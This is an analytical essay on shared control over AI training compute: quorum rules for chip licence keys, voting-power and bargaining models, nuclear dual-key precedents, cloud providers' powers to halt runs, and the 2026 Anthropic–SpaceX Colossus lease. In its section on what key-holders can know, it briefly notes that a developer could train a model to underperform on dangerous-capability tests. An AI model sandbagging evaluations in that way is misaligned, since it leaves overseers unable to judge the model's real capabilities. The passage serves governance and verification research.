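Aarne and Petrie propose that states agree on a set of rules for all the chips instead of approving individual runs. In their basic version, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each change to the rules. Smaller states could share one approver's seat.

Aarne and Petrie also consider a vote in which new rules need k of n votes to pass, with more votes for some states and perhaps a few for large multinational companies. A state could then block new rules alone only if it held at least n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) They expect major states to insist on a blocking share, since a majority could otherwise write rules against them, such as one that slows down a type of chip only one country uses. But a supermajority could also restrain a state that was becoming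 dangerously powerful, so some states might accept the risk of being outvoted if they didn't know which side of such a vote they would be on.

### Five key-holders: an example

The choice of quorum involves two kinds of error: refusing a safe run and approving a dangerous one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five key-holders refuses to sign a safe run 5% of the time and signs a dangerous run 10% of the time. Suppose also that each key-holder's errors are independent of the others'.

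Under unanimity, a good run passes with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%, and a bad run with probability 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. Under three-of-five, the probability is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five sign. For a bad run this is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.86%.

| Signatures needed | Good runs approved | Bad runs approved |
|---|---|---|
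| 1 of 5 | over 99.99% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | over 99.99% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 0.001% |

A four-of-five rule looks attractive on these figures because it blocks about one good run in 44, compared with almost one in four under unanimity, and still approves fewer than one bad run in 2,000. Petrie and colleagues also mention licences that any one of several governments could sign. This protects a chip's owner from a single hostile government, but it is a poor barrier to dangerous runs because stopping one would require every government to refuse.

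The independence assumption matters a great deal. Real key-holders would probably read the same safety report, consult the same few experts and feel the same political pressure. Suppose that in one case in five they all follow a common judgement, which is wrong as often as a single key-holder's would be, and that otherwise they judge independently. Unanimity then approves a bad run with probability

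0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.02,

which is one in 50 instead of one in 100,000. The figure for three-of-five rises from 0.86% to 2.7%. Meanwhile unanimity still blocks 19% of good runs, down from 23%. A moderate amount of shared error therefore removes nearly all the extra safety of unanimity and leaves most of its cost. If the key-holders always err together, five are no better than one under any quorum: they approve 95% of good runs and 10% of bad ones.

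A key-holder may also refuse on purpose. If one of the five never signs, no run can be approved under unanimity, but 98.6% of good runs are still approved under three-of-five. If one always signs, the share of bad runs approved rises to 5.2% under three-of-five but only to one in 10,000 under unanimity.

Unanimity is even more demanding when licences have to be renewed. The 289-day run in the earlier example needs ten 30-day licences. If the key-holders judged each one afresh with the same error rates, a good run would be granted all ten only 7.7% of the time under unanimity, compared with 98.8% under three-of-five. In practice, a key-holder who had signed nine times would probably sign a tenth, so the real difference should be smaller. Still, a group that required unanimity would be wise to make its main decision once and treat renewals as routine unless something had changed.

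### General rules and individual licences

In the example, each run is a separate decision. A ruleset would instead allow any run that met published conditions, such as a limit on total compute. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule generally applies to everyone, so those who set it cannot easily use it against one company. A government that grants licences case by case can target one company by declining to sign.

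However, a rule has to be precise enough for a chip to check, and a chip cannot detect a malicious purpose. Aarne and Petrie add that the rules would concern technology that even its developers don't fully understand. A person can consider evidence that nobody thought of when writing the rule, but could also abuse that discretion.

The two can be combined if only very large runs need a licence. Petrie and colleagues propose granting this licence to developers who have passed an audit. The key-holders would still have discretion over frontier runs, but a published audit standard would make an arbitrary refusal easier to recognise.

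Petrie and colleagues also suggest binding commitments, which involve no outside rule-maker. An owner sets a rule on its own chips that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and the chips can prove this to others. Two rival companies could each commit to the same compute limit and renew the commitment before it expired. If one failed to renew, the other would have some warning. This would suit developers who were willing to slow down but didn't trust each other to. It wouldn't restrain a developer who declined to take part.

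### When key-holders disagree or disappear

The manufacturer has to decide in advance whether a chip stops or carries on under its existing rules when its permission runs out. If the chip stops, a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal, whether the key-holder objects to the run, has lost its key or is just slow to answer. If the chip carries on, a lost key or slow answer does less harm, but a key-holder who wants to delay a new restriction only has to withhold its signature.

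The default also determines who gains from requiring unanimity. If chips stop unless every key-holder signs, the most cautious one can block any run. The most permissive one gains if chips keep running until everyone signs a new restriction, because it can block that restriction. Aarne and Petrie note that, in their own design, a larger group of approvers will generally contain a more risk-tolerant member and so produce weaker rules.

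Under the proposed compromise, a new version of the rules needs every approver's signature, but a majority can extend the old version when it is about to expire. A single state could then block a new rule but could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. This matters particularly if a state has secretly found a way to bypass the locks on its own chips, because without the majority extension, that state could refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

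It is hard to choose how many signatures an extension should need. If one were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres. If a majority were needed and there were only three blocs, two could threaten to withhold the extension unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to which version they are running, although a state could claim that the chips it didn't want to show had been lost in transit. They also suggest keeping each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, so that the approver could not sign two conflicting versions. The details of this still need research.

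Chips could also have a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of modest permissions that a chip returns to when its licence or rules expire. It might allow any work on small clusters, and specific jobs that an authority had already approved, such as running a particular finished model. Disagreement would then halt frontier training but not the services that customers use. Aarne and Petrie think this default stop might even be desirable, since development would need the consent of every major party. But the baseline would be hard to change later, so any loophole in it would be permanent. They also expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

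If two key-holders lose their shares under three-of-five, the other three can still sign, but under unanimity one lost share without a backup stops every renewal. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen and deleted keys among the unsolved problems. Ansari's question about unresponsive signatories suggests that little had changed by 2026.

### What key-holders need to know

A signature means little if the key-holder doesn't know what it is approving. Sastry and colleagues say that the parties must learn the relevant features of a run, but that some details are commercially sensitive. Developers often keep even the amount of compute secret, and only a few of their staff may know some of the information. The problem is worse when a supplier holds a key, because the supplier may compete with the developer. Such a supplier should probably see much less than the regulator.

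Before a run begins, key-holders can examine only the plan: the number of chips, the expected compute, the data, the training method and the safety precautions. By the first renewal, the developer has a saved copy of the weights that evaluators can test, and signed records of what the chips have done. Key-holders therefore have the least evidence when they decide whether to start a run, which is an argument for renewals despite their drawbacks.

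Some facts are relatively easy to prove without revealing much else. Petrie and colleagues explain how guarantee processors could combine their receipts into a statement that a model used less than a given amount of compute, without disclosing the exact figure. The receipts could also contain digital fingerprints of the training data, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor which data it had used. Researchers have also used confidential computing to build a prototype test that hides the model's weights from the evaluators and the questions from the developer.

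Proving that something did not happen is harder. One approach is compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for all the work its chips could have done. The cluster in the earlier example can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If signed records explain 95% of them, about 5.2 × 10^24 remain unexplained. That is too little for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP, but two such months would leave just enough. The key-holders would therefore have to add up the unexplained operations over time.

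*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one way to enforce such reporting. A chip would lose some functions unless someone confirmed receipt of its latest certificate of activity in time.

Records still need checking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. They concede that such a facility would be hard to arrange between rival states. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an inspector could read the detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they remember. This would reveal more to the inspector but depend less on new technology.

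In principle, mathematics could replace much of this trust. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into using such proofs for planned runs, but at present they require too much computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds that heavy overheads have confined these proofs, and the related technique of computing jointly on secret data, to a narrow set of uses. A leading system for joint computation takes about five minutes to produce each token, a word or part of a word, from a language model with 7 billion weights. Training a frontier model with such overheads is infeasible. Secure hardware is far faster, but its users must trust the manufacturer, so the chip maker remains important even when it holds no key.

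A key-holder can't use any of these methods to determine whether a run is safe. A developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to rule this out while keeping the training details private. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is still in its early stages, and judge that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of development. They are more hopeful about physical inspection, which can often substitute for missing technology if governments allow it. For now, a key-holder could probably establish a run's size with fair confidence, but would have to rely largely on the developer's account of what the model might do.

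## How does the power to block differ from the power to start?

When the developer, the chip supplier and a regulator must all approve a training run, each has the same formal right to stop it. But the developer is in a stronger position because it decides what run to propose, while the others can only answer yes or no. Voting theory measures how much each party's approval counts, and bargaining theory shows how much a party gains by making the proposal.

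### Coleman's two measures

The sociologist James Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, separated a member's power to prevent a group from acting from the power to initiate action. He published the work again in 1971, and that is the version most writers cite. The calculation starts with every possible coalition, meaning every set of members who might say yes. A group of n members has 2^n coalitions, including the one in which nobody agrees. Let W be the number that win under the group's rules. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. For a member who is decisive in s coalitions,

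power to prevent = s / W

power to initiate = s / (2^n − W).

A member's power to block is the share of winning coalitions that it could have defeated by refusing. Its power to start is the share of losing coalitions that would have won if it had joined them.

The developer, supplier and regulator can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. If all three must agree, only the coalition of all three wins and the other seven lose. Each party is decisive in the winning coalition, so each scores 1 on prevention and 1/7 on initiation.

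If any two of the three signatures are enough, four coalitions win: the three pairs and the full group. The developer is decisive in the two pairs it belongs to, but not in the full group, because the other two signatures are enough without it. All three parties score 2/4 on both measures.

Now suppose that the developer must sign, along with at least one of the supplier and the regulator. Three coalitions win, and the developer is decisive in all of them, so it scores 1 on prevention and 3/5 on initiation. The supplier is decisive only when it signs with the developer and the regulator does not.

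| Rule | Party | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | Each party | 1 | 1/7 |
| Any two must sign | Each party | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Developer and either other | Developer | 1 | 3/5 |
| Developer and either other | Supplier or regulator | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A dictator would score 1 on both the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, stresses that a member can have total power to prevent action and very little to initiate it. The United States wanted such a position at the International Monetary Fund. It held 33% of the votes when the fund's founders were negotiating, and it proposed requiring a four-fifths majority for major decisions so that none could pass without its support. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, objected that this would also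 "limit the power of the US with respect to changes it may desire". The Americans insisted because they did not trust the new institution. The threshold for special decisions later became 85%, and Leech calculates that at this level every member's power is close to zero on every measure, except for the American power to prevent action.

Anyone who chooses a quorum for chip licences faces the same trade-off. The two formulas have the same numerator, so the ratio between them is the same for every member and depends only on how many coalitions win. With five key-holders there are 32 coalitions.

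| Signatures needed | Winning coalitions | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 31 | 3% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 26 | 15% | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 16 | 38% | 38% |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 67% | 15% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 100% | 3% |

One of Coleman's examples for the top row is a fire alarm, which anyone in a building can set off and hardly anyone can prevent. Another is a stream that any farmer along it can pollute alone, although cleaning it up would probably take a majority. Frontier training today is closer to the stream than to the boardroom, because if five developers each own enough chips to train a dangerous model, any of them can do so whatever the other four decide. A lock that required joint approval would move the decision towards the bottom of the table.

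The bottom rows have a drawback too, since they can make it hard to act at all. Coleman found that the rules of the United Nations Security Council nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made this slightly worse. The original council had 11 members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. If nobody abstains, 57 of its 2,048 possible coalitions can pass a resolution, or 2.8%. In the enlarged council, which has 15 members and needs nine votes, the figure is 2.6%.

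These scores treat every coalition as equally likely. Leech explains that this describes the members' rights and does not predict how they will vote. *Voting Power* (2012) gives versions of the formulas for other probabilities. Suppose that the developer, supplier and regulator each sign 90% of the time, independently, and that all three must sign. A run then passes with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. Each party still scores 1 on prevention, since nothing passes without it. If one party were certain to sign, the chance of passing would rise to 0.81, so its power to initiate is

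(0.81 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729) ≈ 0.30,

about twice the original 1/7. A party's power to start a run therefore depends heavily on how willing the others are, while its power to block under unanimity does not depend on them at all.

### The advantage of making the proposal

Leech notes that Coleman had in mind decisions whose consequences are fixed, such as whether to pass a given law. The members cannot bargain over the content, so it makes no difference who wrote it. But somebody has to choose a training run's size, timing and safety precautions before anyone can sign, and normally only the developer can do this. Under unanimity the supplier has the same scores as the developer, yet it cannot propose a run.

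Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this advantage in local budgeting in the United States, where an official such as a school superintendent proposes a level of spending and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will accept. The voters cannot get the amount they would like best by rejecting the proposal, because nobody will offer it to them.

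The model adapts easily to a supplier with a veto. Suppose the scale of a run is measured in units from 0, which means no run, and the supplier prefers 4 while the developer prefers 10. Each party loses one point for every unit between the outcome and its own preference. The supplier would lose 4 points by refusing, and the same from a run of 8, so it accepts anything up to 8 (assuming that it says yes when the two are equally bad). The developer therefore proposes 8, the closest it can get to 10.

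Refusing may also hurt the supplier, for example through a lost sale. If that loss is 1 point, refusing leaves the supplier 5 points down in total, so it accepts anything up to 9, and the developer proposes 9. If the loss is 2 points, the developer gets the full 10, and the supplier still has a veto but it doesn't affect the result.

If the supplier could make the proposal, it would choose a run of size 4. The developer would accept because it loses 6 points from a run of that size and 10 from no run. In the original example, the power to propose therefore moves the size of the run four units toward the supplier's preference, even though nobody's right to refuse has changed.

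Suppose the developer has enough chips of its own to fall back on a smaller run if the supplier refuses.

| Scale possible without the supplier | Scale of the run that results |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 |

In the example, a developer with no chips gets a run twice as large as a developer who can already reach 4 alone. The supplier wants a run of 4. If refusing would mean no run at all, the supplier will accept a larger run than it wants, and the developer takes advantage of this by proposing one. If refusing would still leave a run of 4, the supplier will accept nothing larger. Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect in public budgets, where most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten to leave them with no service.

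A veto holder who thinks moderate training runs are fine and very large ones dangerous would get closer to its goal if its refusal still allowed a moderate run. For this holder, a total block is a worse threat to make, even though it looks more powerful. For chips, this is an argument for the baseline that Aarne and Petrie considered, under which a chip without a current licence could still do modest work.

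The side that blocks a decision can even win because of what follows. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (Koki and Leonardos, 2018) describes a case from December 2014, when the Greek government needed 180 of 300 votes in parliament to elect a president. The post is largely ceremonial, but the constitution required a general election if the vote failed, so any 121 members could force an election. The opposition did, and its largest party, SYRIZA, came to power in January 2015. SYRIZA could not choose the president, but blocking the vote led to an election that it could win.

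*The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) concedes that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes that the developer knows how large a run the supplier would accept, but the supplier would have an incentive to understate this. The example also leaves out payments. A supplier might accept a larger run for a higher price, in which case the veto would affect the supplier's profits more than the size of the run.

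It also matters whether there is only one vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the last vote. If the possible policies are varied enough, as they are when there is money to divide, she gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. This should worry a member of a three-of-five quorum more than the holder of an absolute veto, who can block any step. In the quorum, a proposer could assemble a different three signatories for each step and gradually leave any one member far worse off.

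### What more veto holders change

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term veto player for anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that adding a veto player can make change harder or make no difference, but can't make it easier. The effect depends on how many players there are and how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose chips already enforce a limit on the size of runs, and changing it needs the consent of both the developer, who prefers 10, and the supplier, who prefers 4. Any limit from 4 to 10 is then impossible to change, because the developer will reject any reduction and the supplier will reject any increase. If a regulator who prefers 2 also gains a veto, every limit from 2 to 10 becomes impossible to change. A regulator who prefers 7 would make no difference, because its preference lies between the other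 two.

A strict veto holder can also help a more moderate one. In the earlier example of a single run, the fallback is no run and there is no penalty for refusing. The regulator who prefers 2 accepts nothing above 4, so the developer has to propose 4 instead of 8. The supplier gets its favourite outcome without using its own veto.

Adding veto holders is therefore a cautious policy only if the status quo is cautious. Most chips in use today need no licence to run, so a treaty that let many states veto its first rules would probably begin with weak rules.

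### Locks and keys on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest practical test of the distinction, because governments have used locks and shared keys on them since the late 1950s. Computer security researcher Bellovin (2004) describes the permissive action link as a cryptographic combination lock on a nuclear weapon and says its original purpose was to restrain America's allies. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the locks.

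President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962). In an attached memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, recommended an electro-mechanical lock that would keep the weapon from working until it received a preset number. He estimated the cost at about $23 million. Wiesner expected the locks to protect well against a mentally ill individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think they could fully protect a weapon seized by a foreign power, because the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

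A locked weapon, like a chip without a licence, cannot be used without permission. But Wiesner noted that headquarters could release the number to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would then be as ready for use as it was before it had a lock.

The code lock on American nuclear bombs gave the United States different powers depending on who flew the aircraft. If an ally flew it, the United States could keep the bomb locked but could not make the ally drop it, so it had only a veto. If the crew was American, the president could release the code and also order the attack. Similarly, a licence key gives a chip supplier only a veto when a customer owns the data centre. Google has its own chips, staff and plans, so with such a key it could start a training run as well as block one.

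Britain and the United States could each veto the launch of Britain's Thor missiles. Under an agreement of 22 February 1958, the United States supplied 60 of the missiles for British crews to operate. The warheads stayed under American control because a US law, the McMahon Act, required it (Harrington Museum, *Thor in the United Kingdom*). A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). The US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) specified that the two leaders would speak personally and decide together.

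With two parties and a unanimity rule, each government scores 1 on Coleman's power to prevent and 1/3 on the power to initiate. The scores are equal, but the vetoes were not equally secure. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers corrected the fault in all the missiles. The Thors never had permissive action links, and Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed them in a crisis. They consider it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British veto, because only one American took part in each launch.

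Britain's veto was firmer than America's because Britain's own people operated the machine. The American veto relied on a lock inside equipment that the British controlled at all times. A supplier is in the same position as the Americans when its customer owns the chips. The developer can stop a run by telling its staff to stop, but the supplier has to rely on a mechanism that the developer's engineers have months to study.

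The demand for speed weakened the American veto further. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, which would have meant a delay of 57 hours if they were all at one American base, or 24 hours if they were at the four main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, a missile could be ready in 15 minutes. The two governments chose to fit them in May 1960, although the US secretary of state had been warned that America could hardly claim exclusive custody of a warhead when its only real control was one of the keys. Longer chip licences involve a similar choice, because they make the system more convenient but leave the key-holder less time to intervene.

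The last Thors left service in August 1963, but the principle of joint decision lasted longer. *A matter of joint decision* records that successive prime ministers and presidents updated and reaffirmed the 1958 procedures.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A missile can do its job for years without being launched, so a lock that wrongly blocks it does no visible harm until a war starts. Developers want to train models all the time, so every mistaken refusal leaves expensive chips idle, and the people who pay for them will press for a weaker lock. A veto over training would have to withstand this pressure every month, which the dual-key system on Thor missiles never faced.

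A warhead also has only one use, so both officers knew exactly what turning their keys would do, whereas a key-holder for chips would not. Once a missile was ready and had its target, the two governments had little to negotiate because they could only launch it or leave it. In the bargaining example, the developer gains its advantage by choosing a scale just small enough for the supplier to accept, but a launch offers no such choice.

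Key-holders have more time to veto a training run than a missile launch. A launch took about 15 minutes and nobody could undo it. A run takes months, so a key-holder who signed at the start can refuse to sign at the next renewal. But a missile is gone once fired, while a completed run leaves a file that the developer can copy to unlocked chips, where the original veto has no force.

The Thor arrangement covered a few sites, with an American officer at each launch and two allied governments that feared the same enemy. AI chips number in the millions, most are in private hands, and some proposals would give keys to rival states or competing companies. Thor therefore shows that shared control can work between allies who can watch each other, but it is weak evidence that a supplier could control a reluctant customer remotely.

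### What a bare veto is worth

In the bargaining example, the supplier ends up with a run of 8 and a loss of 4, the same loss it would have had with no run. Its veto only protected it from a run of 10. The developer chose the proposal, so it took all the gain over having no run. A bare veto thus guarantees its holder an outcome at least as good as refusing, but lets someone else choose among the outcomes that meet that minimum. The more the holder would lose by refusing, the lower the minimum is.

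A veto holder that wants no run at all doesn't need the power to propose. It can refuse every plan and no run will happen, provided that refusing has no downside for it. A veto is therefore a reasonable tool for enforcing a pause, but a poor one for improving the runs that go ahead. A regulator with only a veto can reject a plan with weak safety tests, but it can't write better tests, make the developer use a tenth of the compute for safety research, or have a more careful company train the model instead.

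A veto also protects only against what it covers. Britain could block the launch of the Thor missiles, but the 1958 report did not cover American nuclear forces outside Britain, and it left the United States free to move its British-based air units elsewhere. The prime minister could prevent an attack by those missiles, and the country could still end up in a nuclear war. Similarly, a supplier that blocks one developer gains little safety if another trains a similar model on chips the supplier does not control.

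A veto holder can gain some say in the direction of a run by stating its conditions in advance. If the developer believed that the supplier would reject anything above 5, it would propose 5, since the alternative is no run. The supplier would then have set the terms without making a formal proposal. To do this, the supplier would have to know enough about training to say which runs it would accept, and be able to check that it was getting one. It would also have to convince the developer that it would reject a run of 6, even though it would prefer that run to none.

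## What can a cloud provider or data-centre owner stop?

A supplier that sets conditions on a training run must be able to detect when the developer breaks them and then act. A cloud provider can do both more easily than a chip maker, because the chips stay in a building it controls while the customer uses them. It can stop the work without a lock in the chip, using tools it already has, such as disabling the customer's login or switching off the power.

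### The provider's controls

The mildest step a provider can take is to suspend the account that a customer's engineers use to access their machines and stored files. The engineers can then no longer supervise the run, and they may lose the saved copies of the weights if they kept them only on the provider's storage.

The provider may also control the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines. If so, the provider can cancel one job without stopping the customer's others. But a developer that rents a whole cluster often installs its own scheduler, and then the provider can only take machines away.

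A provider can stop a run almost at once by cutting the links between machines. It can also cut the power, but that stops everything on the circuit, including other customers' work. If it cuts only the internet link, the chips keep computing for a while, but nobody outside can direct them or collect the result. The provider also controls who enters the building, so it can keep the customer's staff out or remove the machines. It can't read the disks if the customer encrypted them and kept the key.

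These controls don't always belong to one company. Some data-centre owners supply only the building, electricity and cooling, while a cloud provider installs the chips and runs the software. Such an owner can't log in to the machines or stop a single job, so it can only switch off a whole room. That is much easier to do when the room has a single tenant, because switching off a shared room also stops other customers' work.

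### What a provider can tell without reading the data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use information they mostly already have to determine how much compute a job has used and what type of work it is, such as large-scale training or running a finished model.

Training a model and serving it to users look different from outside. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, exchange heavy traffic with each other and send little to the internet. A chatbot service uses many small groups of chips, and its traffic rises and falls with customer use over the day. A developer could probably disguise one as the other, but only by wasting expensive computing capacity.

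A provider can start estimating the amount of computation from its own bills. A customer that rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days can perform at most about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, or about 4 × 10^25 at 40% of peak speed. The provider can therefore rule out a run much above 10^26 operations, but it needs more data, such as the chips' power consumption, to narrow the range.

Neither fact shows whether the model is dangerous. A provider that notices a very large run would still need somebody else to judge whether it should go ahead.

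### Providers as gatekeepers

Heim, Fist and colleagues wanted governments to use providers as intermediaries that would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. In the mildest version, a provider checks who its large customers are and who owns them, much as a bank does before it opens an account. A stricter version requires the provider to tell a regulator when a customer's use passes a threshold.

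Under the most demanding proposal, a developer would have to show a certificate from an approved auditor before the provider assigned it a large cluster. The provider would only have to check that the certificate was genuine and covered the planned run, so it wouldn't need to understand AI safety.

A developer can easily get round a threshold that each provider applies separately. It could train a model for 4 × 10^25 operations with one provider, move the saved weights to a second for the same amount of training, and then do the same with a third. The model would have used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but no provider would have seen more than a third of them. The providers would not need a fast connection between them, because only the saved weights move. To catch this, a regulator would have to collect the smaller totals from every provider and add them up, and would learn a good deal about each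 developer's business. Providers abroad would have to report too, which is one reason Heim, Fist and colleagues thought international agreement essential.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators took up remote access to chips again in November 2026, but for most of the time in between, providers chose their customers by contract. One of these contracts became public in unusual detail because both companies were preparing to sell shares.

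### The Colossus lease

Anthropic leased the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX on 6 May 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter they grew at an 80-fold annual rate. The Tech Portal reported that new capacity from Amazon and Google could not arrive quickly enough.

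Anthropic said it would use the chips to serve its paying subscribers, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, so the lease is not clearly a case about training. But if Anthropic lost the chips, it would have to find others for its customers, and it might well take them from training.

SpaceX trains the rival Grok models, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, 2026). Musk now wrote on X that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and been impressed, and that SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. He added that SpaceX kept a right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". The software developer Simon Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm,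 and called this a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic (*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026).

### What the filings add to Musk's posts

This right may exist only in Musk's post. Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention it and that the contract might not include it, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation a few days later.

Other terms are better documented, because SpaceX summarised them in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. In the 20 May version, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors, reports that staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission then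 asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreement itself.

On 28 May Musk wrote that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus to Anthropic for multiple years. He described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight", but would give Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reported these remarks, which seemed to contradict the prospectus.

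SpaceX amended the prospectus four days later. *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) quoted the new wording, under which the 90 days' notice applies after an initial three months, for a total of about 180 days. Musk's post, read literally, would add the notice to the 180 days, so the filing is the better guide. Anthropic would pay the $45 billion if neither side ended the deal.

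| Term | Source |
|---|---|
| $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May |
| 90 days' notice by either side | Both companies' prospectuses |
| An initial period of three months | SpaceX's amended prospectus, 1 June |
| A "reasonable off-ramp" for Anthropic | Musk's post, 28 May |
| SpaceX might need the chips back | Musk's posts, 28 May and 1 June |
| SpaceX may reclaim the chips if the AI harms humanity | Musk's post, May; unconfirmed in the contract |

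SpaceX's statements to investors leave it unclear whether the company expected to need the chips. It told them it had "sufficient capacity" for its own models and its customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* But it also warned them that it needed significantly more AI chips than it could currently get, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX might not want Colossus 1 back in any case. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for Grok because of slow connections to its other data centres and a mix of chip generations.

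The clause about harming humanity would mainly let SpaceX act sooner. Once the initial period is over, SpaceX can leave on 90 days' notice anyway, and its summary of the terms doesn't mention needing a reason. The clause is also too vague to have much influence on a training run in advance, because Anthropic has no test it could apply to a plan.

### How much training fits into 90 days

A 90-day notice leaves a tenant time for a great deal of work. If each of 220,000 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as an H100 does at 40% of its peak, together they would perform

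220,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

before the lease ended. That is nearly seven times the 10^26 threshold in the Biden order. The figure is rough, since the chips at Colossus 1 differ, but a provider that gave notice on the first day of a three-month run would probably see the run finish. A 90-day operating licence is a faster veto, with an average delay of 45 days.

SpaceX could still physically cut the power the same day. Doing so outside the terms of the contract would be a breach, and Anthropic could sue, but a court would probably award damages long after the run had stopped. The notice period therefore protects a tenant only to the extent that the landlord fears the consequences of breaking it.

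### A larger deal, and a costlier refusal

The companies enlarged the deal instead of ending it. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and it kept the same terms in an amended version on 10 November. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported that payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. Anthropic could pay less than the full amount, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027. The first contracts could therefore end in late April 2027.

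In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts circulated on X. According to the summary, the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice.

SpaceX now depends on the rent. Anthropic provided about 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg figures in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies. In the bargaining example of the developer and the supplier, a supplier that loses more by refusing accepts a larger run. By the same reasoning, SpaceX's power to withdraw the chips is a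 weaker threat than it was in May, although Anthropic would also have more to lose.

### A chip maker that chooses the tenants

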